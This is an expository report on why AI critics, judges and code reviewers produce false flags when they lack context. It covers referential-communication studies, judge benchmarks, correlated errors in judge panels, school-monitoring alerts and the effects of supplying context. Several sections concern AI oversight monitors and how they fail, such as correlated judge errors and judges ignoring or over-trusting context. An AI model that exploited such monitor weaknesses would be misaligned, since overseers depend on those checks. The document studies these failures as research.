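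Some failures in these games have nothing to do with conversation. Bingham tested six image-text models, which are simpler systems that score how well text fits a picture. Given only a director's first message and the twelve tangrams, they chose the right figure 15–39% of the time, compared with about 77–80% for people. Bingham then built a program that searched the web for images matching the message and compared their shapes with the tangrams, using techniques from the early 2000s. It did as well as the best of the six models.

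A model may therefore score low on tangrams because it is bad at recognising odd shapes, rather than because it lacks common ground with the speakers. The same distinction separates a critic that received the note about the gateway but failed to use it from one that never received it.

### AI models as partners

In most tests of newer models, the models have taken part in the conversation. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play a basket-matching game by text chat in January 2026. The director described twelve baskets, the matcher chose from sixteen, and each pair played four rounds. The table shows how accuracy changed.

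| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Average change in accuracy per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | up 4.0 points |
| Human | GPT-5.2 | 22 | down 1.1 points (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | down 5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Human | 17 | down 15.3 points |

Human pairs got better with practice while using fewer words. People following GPT-5.2's descriptions did worst. Its descriptions became shorter, as a human director's do, but they also reused less of the wording from the round before. A matcher who had learned one name for a basket might then have been given a different name for it, which could account for some of the decline. The researchers turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to make it answer at the speed of a conversation, so it may be able to do better than it did here.

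Jones and colleagues (2026) got very different results from a similar game with tangrams. Their pairs of AI models improved until they made almost no mistakes, and did better than the human pairs. Members of both teams then investigated why the results differed in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, June 2026).

In each of 40 five-round games, the same model, either GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5, played both director and matcher. Half the games used a prompt like the one from January, with instructions to be informative but concise. The other half used a prompt like Jones and colleagues', with explicit instructions to shorten descriptions from round to round.

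Accuracy was high with both prompts, but the models used far fewer words with the explicit instruction. Under the general instruction, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 averaged 710, and these counts fell only modestly over the game. The explicit instruction cut them by 63% and 76%. With the explicit instruction, GPT-5.5 settled on labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", repeated them exactly, and still placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly in the last round. A few games with this instruction were less accurate, and labels like "dark round basket" may have been too vague to distinguish one picture from many similar ones.

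The prompts account for the difference in length, but not for the difference in GPT-5.2's accuracy, which fell in January and stayed high in June even with the January-style prompt. Accuracy probably stayed high because the model had more information about earlier rounds. In January, it kept the words of those rounds but not the pictures. In June, it also kept the pictures, with feedback on the answers, so it could check which basket a name had referred to. The team also corrected parts of the software and made other changes between the two studies, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of this added information.

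The explanation does fit work by Tan and colleagues (2025), which the June paper summarises. Their models quickly got better at identifying tangrams when they received relevant earlier conversation, especially conversation about the same figure. The explanation also fits Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's finding that people gained little from hearing an earlier game without seeing the cards.

Two copies of one model are likely to interpret a basket similarly, so one will probably understand a label the other produces. The near-perfect scores of AI pairs therefore don't show that a model could follow a human team's shorthand. Jones and colleagues also paired people with AI models, and those pairs did poorly, even when the researchers prompted the model to write shorter, more humanlike descriptions. A critic might therefore follow the terse notes of an AI agent built on the same model more easily than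 it follows Ruth and Owen, though none of these experiments tested that.

### From matching pictures to finding faults

None of these experiments asked an outsider to judge whether anything was wrong. In the matching games, the right answer is always among the pictures, and the overhearer can see all of them. The overhearers' scores therefore show how much people lose by not taking part, even when they have all the materials. Ruth's critic has no list of possible explanations that includes the gateway. A critic that also lacks some of the facts would presumably do worse than the overhearers did.

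A critic can still do its job without understanding every phrase. It can catch an addition error in an expense report, for example, without knowing what the team's nickname for the project means. The experiments are most relevant when a critic's flag depends on what somebody meant.

A player who picks the wrong picture also gets just one card wrong, whereas a critic that misunderstands can make either kind of error. Suppose Owen says on the call, "the gateway covers that." If the critic takes "that" to mean the login page, it may flag a safe deletion. If it takes "that" to include other services that the gateway doesn't protect, it may later pass a dangerous change. The matching scores don't show which error would be more common. The critic also might not notice its mistake, since people, at least, tend to be too confident that they have understood.

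A critic can look up earlier messages it missed, whereas Schober and Clark's late overhearers could replay what they had heard but couldn't go back to the two rounds they had missed. A critic that sees "the second gateway" in this week's chat can search for the messages in which the team first used the name. This helps only if the team wrote the explanation down and the critic can find it. Access to a record also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. The older models that Wang and colleagues tested could consult the whole transcript for every choice and still did badly.

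Some of what the partners relied on may never have been put into words. *Discourse and Dialogue* (Brennan, Kuhlen and Charoy, 2018) describes the end of a research group's meeting, when somebody had to volunteer to present the following week. Herb said "ok, now, next week", looked around the table and caught Susan's eye. Susan said "ok, I will", and Herb said "right". Everyone in the room understood what she had agreed to do. A critic with a perfect transcript could tell that Susan had agreed to something, but not what it was. If she then gave the presentation, the critic might report that nobody had assigned it to her.

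An outsider could still be useful for spotting misunderstandings between the partners, such as Ruth and Owen meaning different checks by "the old check". Sarkar and colleagues (2025), whose work Zeng and colleagues summarise in the January paper, had language models read transcripts of people working on a task together and look for signs that they had misunderstood each other. The models recognised some of these signs but often missed subtler ones. They did best where one partner had asked the other to clarify something, and so had probably already noticed that something was unclear.

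## How missing context turns into false flags

Ruth's diff shows that a permission check has gone. It doesn't show whether anything else in the system does the same job. A person who noticed that gap might stop and ask, but a critic that has to return a verdict will usually return one. It gets there in four steps:

1. The critic meets a gap. Here, the missing fact is whether something else checks permissions.
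2. It fills the gap with a default assumption, typically whatever holds in most similar cases. Here, it assumes that nothing else checks them.
3. It judges the item under that assumption. With no check anywhere, any customer could read any other customer's invoices.
4. It reports the verdict without the assumption. Hanna reads that customers can now see each other's invoices.

The reasoning is still correct at the end of step three. "If nothing else checks permissions, this change exposes every invoice" is true, and Hanna would know from it exactly what to ask Ruth. Step four turns that true conditional into a false statement, and Hanna no longer knows which fact to check.

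The critic's default assumption is often sensible because it holds for most teams. But when everyone on a team takes an unusual arrangement for granted, they rarely mention it in their notes, so the critic usually can't tell that the assumption is wrong.

A critic's default when it lacks context can also favour the author. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a judge assessing an answer that said its sources gave no price for adding a second floor to a house. The sources did give a price, but the judge passed the answer three times because it did not have them.

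### Evidence for the default assumption

It is hard to show directly that a model works through these steps, but several results are consistent with this. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. The judge flagged 20% of the correct answers when it was given only the answer, and 54% when it was also given the question. The question contained no evidence about whether the answer was right. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it led the judge to settle on its own answer and then treat anything different as an error. Because the two prompts also differed in wording, Kumar and colleagues could not isolate this cause.

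They found something similar with summaries of news articles. A judge given a list of possible error types but not the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences and 80% of the correct ones, which is not much better than flagging everything. The 80% is high partly because a complaint in any one of three runs counted as a flag. They also tested a program built on a small model that checks only whether one text follows from another. Without a source, it called every claim unsupported, because it reports a fault whenever it finds no support in its input.

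*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) sorts 4,190 explanations that five models gave for rejecting programs labelled correct. In 14.1% of them, the model had added a requirement that the task did not state. In smaller groups, the model assumed a stricter input type than the task called for, or imagined a crash without evidence. In these three groups, the model seems to have filled a gap in its context with a guess. But in the largest group, 48.2%, the model simply claimed that the program's logic was wrong.

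Many of those programs may really have been wrong, though. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found that the test code for one of the three benchmarks defined its checks but never ran them. Farrag then examined 135 programs that had survived a first clean-up of the labels but that at least one model had rejected. Of these, 77 were defective, 29 were ambiguous, and only 23 showed no defect (the other six kept a classification from an earlier check).

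The ambiguous cases are the most relevant here. If a written requirement is unclear about whether a program must handle negative numbers, for example, a reviewer and the person who wrote the label can make different assumptions without either of them misreading it.

The measured rate of false rejections was also lower with corrected labels. The models Jin and Chen tested rejected an average of 60.7% of the supposedly correct programs when the prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. Farrag's newer models rejected 20.3% under the same scoring, and 5.9% on a set of programs with corrected labels. When the prompt asked only for a verdict, they rejected 3.7% of that set, possibly because asking for a fix suggests that the program is wrong.

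So a flag that looks invented may point to a real bug that the author overlooked, and a count of false alarms is only as accurate as its labels. Lin and colleagues' count of CodeRabbit's false positives has a similar weakness because it started from comments that developers had rejected.

### Where the gaps are

RoastMyPost is an experimental tool that uses language models to check blog posts. Its users have reported mistakes from three kinds of gap.

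An AI critic may wrongly flag a claim because it can't see the rest of the document. One tool splits a post into chunks and checks each one separately. A user found that its fallacy checker kept faulting a post's introduction for wild leaps of logic, although the justification came in the second half. The checker treated claims as unsupported if the support wasn't in the same chunk. The tool's developer agreed that chunking often causes errors of this kind. But chunking may not be the whole explanation, because a final step receives the full post and is supposed to discard bad comments. If the complaints about the introduction got through that step, the model that ran it had the justification in its input and didn't use it properly.

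The same user said that the tool had found two real problems, a misstatement about how language models process text and an extra "the". Neither depended on anything later in the post, so a critic that sees only one chunk can find faults like these.

Critics can also lack information about recent events. A second user reported that the fallacy checker had denied the existence of GPT-5 and Grok 4, two models that companies had already released. To save money, the checker did not use web search, so it had only its underlying model's training to rely on, and it treated products it had no record of as nonexistent. Critics that judge safety have the same difficulty with new concepts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested judges on requests that mentioned concepts they couldn't have learned about, and found that a short explanation in the prompt could make a large difference.

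This gap is unusual because the critic could estimate it. A developer knows roughly when its model's training data ends, and the date on a post is usually easy to find. If the post is newer than the training data, an unfamiliar product name is weak evidence of an error.

The third gap is fictional framing. The second user's post quoted *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI that features an invented company called OpenBrain. The fact checker flagged the user for believing that OpenBrain was real. It had treated statements from the scenario as the user's own claims, as it would in ordinary prose. A phrase such as "in the scenario" marks what follows as fiction, sometimes for pages, and a tool that works in chunks can easily lose it. The developer acknowledged that the checkers have trouble separating real claims from statements inside a fictional scenario.

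In code, the missing context is often in another function or file. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examined 5,896 false positives from tools that search whole projects for security holes. It traced 861 of them, or 14.6%, to context the tools couldn't reach because it lay across a function boundary. Some tools also reported that dangerous data could reach a sensitive part of a program even though a sanitizer, code that makes such data harmless, stood in the way. This closely resembles Ruth's case, with a sanitizer in place of the gateway. Far more of the false positives, 63.3%, came from misclassifying particular points in the program.

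Critics can also lack standards that people apply but don't write down. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges with human raters on material that included essays by learners of English. The human raters' average mark, rounded to the nearest level, was a 4 or 5 in 36.3% of cases. None of the first five AI judges gave those levels more than 4.2% of the time. One possible explanation is that the raters shared a sense of what counts as good for a learner, while the AI judges had only the written criteria and took them at face value.

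Rao and Callison-Burch developed this explanation after looking at the errors, and they present it as exploratory. A sixth judge, Perplexity's Decider, is an exception to it. The Decider had the same written criteria as the others, but in one test setup it matched the raters' rounded average mark 51.0% of the time, about as often as individual raters matched the rounded average of their fellow raters (51.4%). It may have learned suitable conventions in training, or the other judges may just tend not to give high marks.

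A safety check that doesn't track what a user has authorised can also wrongly flag an authorised action as an attack. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found this with AI agents.

### Jokes and homework

School monitoring involves several of these gaps at once. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press article, gives more of the conversation that led to the arrest of the 13-year-old in Tennessee. Her friends had been calling her "Mexican", which she isn't. One of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, and she replied with a line about killing Mexicans. Taken literally, the exchange names a target and a day. Gaggle, the software monitoring her school account, raised an alert.

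The flag seems to rest on two default assumptions, that people mean what they write and that a message is about what its words are usually about. Both are reasonable for a message between strangers but much weaker among friends who have spent the morning teasing each other. The software may have lacked the conversation. But Gaggle monitors the accounts that the girl and her classmates were using, so it may also have had some of the teasing in its input and failed to connect it with the joke. Her mother complained that the technology picks up words without looking at context, which fits either possibility.

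The people who received the alert could have found out more in a few minutes by talking to the friends. A 2023 Tennessee law made that less likely by requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. A court later confined the girl to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended, which was to catch early warning signs before a problem reached the police. He said he wished the school had treated the incident as a "teachable moment".

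The best figures on how often false flags happen come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained records of Gaggle's alerts through a public records request. Over ten months, the software alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

When software flags homework, it has usually misidentified the kind of text. A pupil who writes about suicide in an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* is doing the assignment, but the same sentence in a private message could be a cry for help. One former pupil, Natasha Torkzaban, said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". In that case the software misidentified the kind of text and arguably flagged the wrong person, since the essay was her friend's.

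In another case, the school called pupils from a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had detected what it classed as nudity. An automatic process had already deleted the photos from their Google Drives, so only pupils who had kept copies on their own devices could show that it was a false alarm. The district later changed the software's settings to reduce false alerts.

Judging these tools by the anecdotes alone understates the case for them. Officials in Lawrence said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In Florida, a similar product called Lightspeed Alert picked up a threat against a teacher that two pupils had typed on a school computer and then deleted, and staff removed the pair within about five minutes, according to a pupil who reported on it for the school newspaper. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems says the software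 helps understaffed schools notice warning signs early.

Real threats are rare, so an alert system is doing reasonably well if more than one in three of its alerts deserves attention. If each alert led only to a quiet conversation with a counsellor, many parents would accept two needless conversations for every useful one. They might feel differently if the alerts went to the police. It's hard to tell how many of the dozens of threats would have come to light anyway, and companies generally don't publish their rates of false alerts.

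If better information had let the software in Lawrence recognise all homework, it would have avoided roughly a quarter of its false alarms, but more than half of the remaining alerts would still have been false.

### The arithmetic of a false flag

An invented example shows how much hidden context can hurt an otherwise good critic. The critic reviews 1,000 items and flags 18 of the 20 that are faulty. Like Ruth's diff, 98 of the 980 sound items look faulty to anyone who lacks the hidden context. The critic flags 80% of those 98, but only 1% of the other 882.

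The last column shows what happens if the critic receives enough context to remove nine-tenths of the false flags that the missing context caused.

| Items | Number | Flags without context | Flags with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Sound, but look faulty without context | 98 | 78.4 | 7.8 |
| Other sound items | 882 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 105.2 | 34.7 |
| Precision | | about 17% | about 52% |

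When the critic can't see the shared context, about five in six of its flags are wrong, even though it catches 90% of the faults and makes very few mistakes on ordinary items. Most of the false flags come from less than a tenth of the items.

Better reasoning alone would barely help. Even if a critic caught all 20 faults and flagged none of the 882 ordinary items, it would still raise 78.4 false flags without the hidden context, so its precision would be about 20%.

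The general formula makes it easier to see which numbers matter. Let F be the number of faulty items, S the number of sound ones, and r the critic's recall. Let g be the share of sound items that look faulty without context, c the share of those that the critic flags, and e the share of the other sound items that it flags. Then:

precision = rF / (rF + S × [g × c + (1 − g) × e])

In the example, g × c is 8% and (1 − g) × e is 0.9%, so missing context causes about nine times as many false flags as everything else. The result depends heavily on g, the share of sound items that look faulty without context. If g were 2% instead of 10%, precision would start at about 42%. A team that describes its changes thoroughly lowers g without modifying the critic.

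The example also assumes that the critic would raise the same 18 correct flags if it had the context. In practice, the context might reveal new faults or lead the critic to drop a correct flag.

The base rate of bugs also affects what share of a critic's rejections are right. Farrag's reviewers worked on short programs with written requirements, where little context was hidden. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, they rejected about 99% of the buggy programs and 5.9% of the sound ones, judged by the corrected labels. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, about 65% of the rejections from a critic with these rates will be right. If only 2 in 100 are buggy, as in the invented example, the figure falls to about 26%.

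A precision of 17% is realistic for code review, at least with older models. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested several review tools on 1,000 real sets of code changes, half of which needed further work. The best precision, from a tool that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 16.7%. The benchmark counted a comment as false unless it matched a problem on record for that change, so some of the "false" comments may have been good advice.

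### Why more critics don't fix it

If one critic is unreliable, taking a majority vote among several works well against random errors. A critic that flags 1% of ordinary items by chance will rarely flag the same one as two others.

Majority voting doesn't work for a fact that none of the critics has. Three critics that receive only Ruth's diff have the same gap and are likely to fill it in the same way. The next table applies majority voting to the invented example, assuming that all the critics have the error rates given above and that, for each type of item, they raise flags independently of one another.

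| Critics voting | Correct flags | False flags from missing context | Other false flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 78 | 9 | 17% |
| 3 | 19 | 88 | fewer than 1 | 18% |
| 9 | 20 | 96 | almost none | 17% |

Voting nearly eliminates random false alarms and catches more faults, but it makes the context problem worse. Each critic has an 80% chance of flagging a sound item that looks faulty, so occasionally one critic correctly passes it and the majority overrules that critic. If the critics instead all failed on the same 78 items, voting would not change that number.

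Real AI judges are less independent than this even when they can see all the context. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened less than once. When the judges were unanimous they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Kohli summarises this as an effective number of votes:

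effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. More judges of the same kind could not raise it above about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with an average of about 67.5% for the nine judges individually and 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% by voting. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

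Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of the most confident errors made by Jev, a judge that returns only probabilities, and compared them with three language models' answers on the same items. In 96% of cases the language models gave the same wrong answer. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. For more expensive models from the same companies, the figure was 94.8%. Some of these errors are debatable, since the human raters had often disagreed about the items. Still, no panel in the study did reliably better than its best member.

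Using models from different companies only partly reduces shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer are especially likely to make the same mistakes, but so are individually accurate models, whoever made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), as Rao and Callison-Burch summarise it, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different companies.

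These studies measure shared errors of every kind, and most don't separate missing context from shared habits of reasoning. The two probably reinforce each other. Models trained on similar text will learn to treat similar things as normal, so they will tend to choose the same default. In Jin and Chen's study, the same four kinds of explanation were the most common for all five models.

Replacing the panel with one stronger critic runs into the same limit. Kumar and colleagues asked three judges, the most expensive priced at 10 to 17 times the cheapest, to decide whether a document they did not have supported certain claims. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The weakest judge with the document did far better than the strongest without it. A critic's general knowledge can sometimes make up for a missing document, but it doesn't include information about Ruth's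 gateway.

A unanimous panel may be worse for Hanna than a single critic, because nine identical reports look like strong evidence. Before giving them extra weight, she needs to know whether any of the nine had information the others lacked. One critic that can see the gateway's configuration could be right while the other eight are wrong, and a majority vote would discard its answer.

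## What changes when the critic is given context

Researchers measure how much context helps by running the same critic on the same work with and without it. Context often makes a critic more accurate, but it can also lead the critic to flag more issues, and some critics ignore the context or rely on it too much.

### Code reviewers that can look around

Trębacz and colleagues compared two versions of a code reviewer using OpenAI's GPT-5. One had only the diff, while the other could also search the whole repository and run code. Experienced engineers rated the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With the extra access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

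A reviewer with these tools could search for other code that checks permissions and find Ruth's gateway, if the gateway's settings were in a repository it could open. The comparison added repository access and code execution together, so it doesn't show which helped more.

The engineers who rated the comments were also outsiders to the code. In a talk about the project, Trębacz says even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Trębacz also describes dismissing comments on familiar code, then realizing after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

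OpenAI therefore also tracks what authors do after a comment. Inside the company, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of comments. The rate is 53% for comments on human-written code and 46% for those on code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

These rates don't measure what context adds, because they all come from the finished reviewer, and OpenAI gives no comparable rate for a reviewer with only the diff. They don't measure precision either. An author may accept a doubtful suggestion because Codex can make the change in seconds, or ignore a correct one because the release is due. The rates also don't account for faults the reviewer missed.

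When an AI agent writes the code, more of the history is written down, in a log of the agent's messages, searches, edits and test results. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether this log helps a separate reviewer. Three coding models each attempted 113 programming tasks, and a reviewer built on GPT-5.6 Sol examined the 339 results using two review tools. To score the reviews, a model compared each result with a reference solution and listed 882 problems in total. The table shows the average share of these problems that the reviewer found. The reviewer could read the repository in every case.

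| What the reviewer had besides the code | Recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full log | 25.9% |
| The full log, consulted after a first look at the code | 27.1% |
| The full log, with an instruction to pick out useful evidence first | 27.8% |
| Only the written messages from the log | 29.0% |
| Questions drawn from the log, each linked to its evidence | 30.4% |

The written messages alone helped more than the full log that contained them. Reviewers with the full log opened only about 10% of its text, and on code written by GPT-5.6 Sol they did slightly worse than reviewers without it. How the researchers selected and organised the material mattered at least as much as the amount they supplied.

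Some of the improvement may have come simply from knowing the task. The log begins with the user's request. The reviewer without the log had no description of what the code was supposed to do, and may have missed some problems as a result.

Luo and colleagues did not measure precision, but the reviewer made 1,994 comments with the list of questions and 1,945 without the log, so commenting more does not alone explain why it found more problems. In one set of reviews, it found 71 of the listed problems both ways and another 58 only with the questions, but with the questions it missed 28 that it found without the log. Some of those differences may be random variation between runs.

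### Advice judged with and without the person

Companies often add context to code review to reduce false alarms. When a critic judges personal advice, context can instead reveal problems that had looked harmless.

For example, Kempermann and colleagues found that scores for answers to highly vulnerable users dropped from 5 to 3 out of 7 when the judge saw the user's profile. The profiles came from people with professional experience in health care or finance, and covered details such as income, debt and chronic illness. For users with low vulnerability, the profile left the score at about 5 or raised it towards 6, so the judge did not mark answers down merely because it had a profile. Without one, it seems to have assumed an average user.

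Users might solve the problem themselves by mentioning their circumstances. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question, collected new answers and scored them again. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge without the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and those users said they were most likely to mention. The two top-five lists shared about four facts on average.

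The researchers did not check the judge against human experts, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their exact size.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, made a similar comparison using real conversations from ChatGPT histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 health conversations, the researchers could build a profile from what the person had revealed in earlier chats. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored ChatGPT's replies with and without that profile. The table shows the share of conversations that Gemini rated high-risk, meaning a score of 3 or below.

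| Country | Conversations | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

Depending on the country, 25.2–26.3% of the conversations rated low-risk became high-risk once the judge had the profile. Only 5.6–9.9% of those rated high-risk became low-risk. In India, adding the profile created roughly 180 new high-risk ratings per 1,000 conversations and removed fewer than 30.

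Ratings of fitness advice changed most. The judge rated 28–38% of fitness conversations high-risk without profiles, depending on the country, and 55–68% with them. Advice to lift heavy weights may suit most people who ask for it, but it could injure someone who has recently had surgery.

Random variation could explain part of the overall increase, since an answer that already has the top score can only go down. It would not easily explain why the odds of becoming high-risk were about three times as high for fitness conversations as for general health information, after the researchers accounted for the original score and the user's country, age and gender.

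The judge's new ratings may still be wrong. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk without a profile and found a concrete failure in each, but this check didn't cover the ratings that changed once the judge had the profile. The 5,657 conversations were riskier than average, so the percentages don't describe health conversations in general.

Whether context adds or removes flags depends partly on what the critic assumes by default. Ruth's critic assumes that nothing else checks permissions, so it drops a flag when it learns about the gateway, but a judge of fitness advice assumes a reasonably healthy user and may have to add a flag when told about an operation. A company that gets more flags after supplying context needs to check which of the changed verdicts are right before concluding that the context made the critic worse.

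### Critics that keep to their first answer

Critics may not use the context they receive. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety checks. The judges labelled users' requests as safe or unsafe according to a written policy.

The researchers measured two properties. Context-sensitivity is how often a judge changes its verdict when it receives information about the request. Steerability is how often it changes its verdict when the policy changes:

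sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ + cᵢ, s) ≠ f(xᵢ, s)]

steerability = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ, s′) ≠ f(xᵢ, s)]

Here N is the number of requests, xᵢ is one request, cᵢ is the information about it, s is the original policy, s′ is the changed policy and f is the judge's verdict. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match, so both measures are the share of verdicts that change. If extra information changes 30 verdicts out of 200, the judge's sensitivity is 15%.

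A change can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one, so the researchers measured accuracy as well. One of their measures was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. For example, a critic with 40% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of about 0.53.

The first sensitivity test used 194 requests that contained slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, roughly when the judges' training data ends. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average. One judge gained 0.09, while another got slightly worse. Explanations that belonged to other requests did almost no harm.

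In a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining local terms did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms. In both sets, judges changed their verdicts more often when a request contained words rare on the web. Context therefore seems to help most with subjects a judge knows little about.

The judges had more trouble with new rules. One altered policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a question about where to find help. On the multilingual requests, following these policies required a judge to change more than 15% of its verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Removing the original policy hardly affected their accuracy, which suggests they mostly applied standards they had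 learned in training.

An inability to follow written rules doesn't fully explain the judges' failures. When a policy declared ball sports unsafe and everything else safe, most judges labelled all the examples correctly. The exceptions included the Claude models, which mislabelled at least 15% of the genuinely dangerous requests that had nothing to do with sport. When the researchers removed any mention of safety and asked the judges to sort requests into "class 1" and "class 2" using the same definitions, steerability to the altered policies more than doubled.

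If the results for safety judges carry over to code review, Ruth's team will have more success giving the critic a fact about the code, such as "the gateway checks every invoice request", than a rule, such as "services here don't need their own permission checks". A critic that has learned the opposite rule from years of published security advice may keep objecting even after the team states its own.

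Resistance to new rules can also be useful. If anyone could change a safety judge's standards by adding a sentence to its instructions, people would use that to get harmful requests through.

### Critics that trust a record too much

Judges can also rely on context that other evidence should make them doubt. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* with RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. New RFCs sometimes replace old ones, and the judges had to decide whether an answer cited one that was still in force on a given date.

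The judges always had the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents, but the researchers removed sentences that said one had replaced the other. Some judges also got a line from a record of which documents had replaced which. When the record was correct, these judges caught all or nearly all of 48 outdated citations. They also raised fewer false alarms about documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced.

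The researchers then deleted half the entries, so the record listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 citations to those documents each judge caught as outdated.

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
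| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The judges missed most of the outdated citations even when the record used the true wording "no replacement recorded". In nearly all the misses under the "in force" wording, the judge reported no problem, so a reader would not have known that the documents and the record might conflict.

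When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the problems they had stopped catching, but false alarms about amended documents also returned. GPT-5.5 raised none with the unlabelled record and eight with the warning, the same number as without any record. The warning seems to have made it disregard the record rather than weigh it against the documents.

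A critic of Ruth's change could make the same mistake. Suppose its input includes a list of services the gateway protects, and the list omits the delay for European customers. The critic might pass the change even if another document in its input shows that the European gateway is not yet running.

One possible explanation for why judges resist a new safety policy but accept a faulty record is that training gives them firm standards about self-harm and little information about the status of a particular RFC. Neither study tested this directly. Shah and colleagues also cite mixed results from earlier work. AI code auditors found fewer problems after another analysis tool gave them false assurances, but judges given a wrong reference answer often ignored it.

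Sometimes nobody can supply the missing fact, for example when a claim concerns this morning's news. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried giving the critic general guidance instead. They briefed OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and reminded it that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false.

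The model then rated the believability of 280 claims about events after its training, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without the briefing, it rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones on average. With the briefing, the gap was 2.06 points, because ratings of true claims rose and ratings of false claims fell.

The reminder mattered for a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims for which it reported having no factual basis, learning the strategies without the reminder cut the gap from 0.88 to 0.44 points, because it became more doubtful of true claims. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96 points. Similarly, a list of common security mistakes might make a code critic too suspicious unless the list also explains that these patterns can be harmless.

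All the false claims in this experiment came from an AI model, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The briefing may therefore have helped the evaluators recognise a style of writing. In a separate experiment with 749 people, the briefing did not significantly improve average judgement. A critic also can't learn from such general guidance whether Ruth's company has a gateway.

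### Choosing what to supply

Adding more code to a prompt doesn't necessarily help. In *SWE-PRBench*, Deepak Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 100 sets of code changes. The simplest prompt contained the diff and a short summary. Fuller versions added surrounding code and then outlines of the tests. All eight models scored lower with the fullest prompt than with the simplest. For two models whose results Kumar breaks down, scores halved on problems that depend on surrounding code, which the extra material should have made easier.

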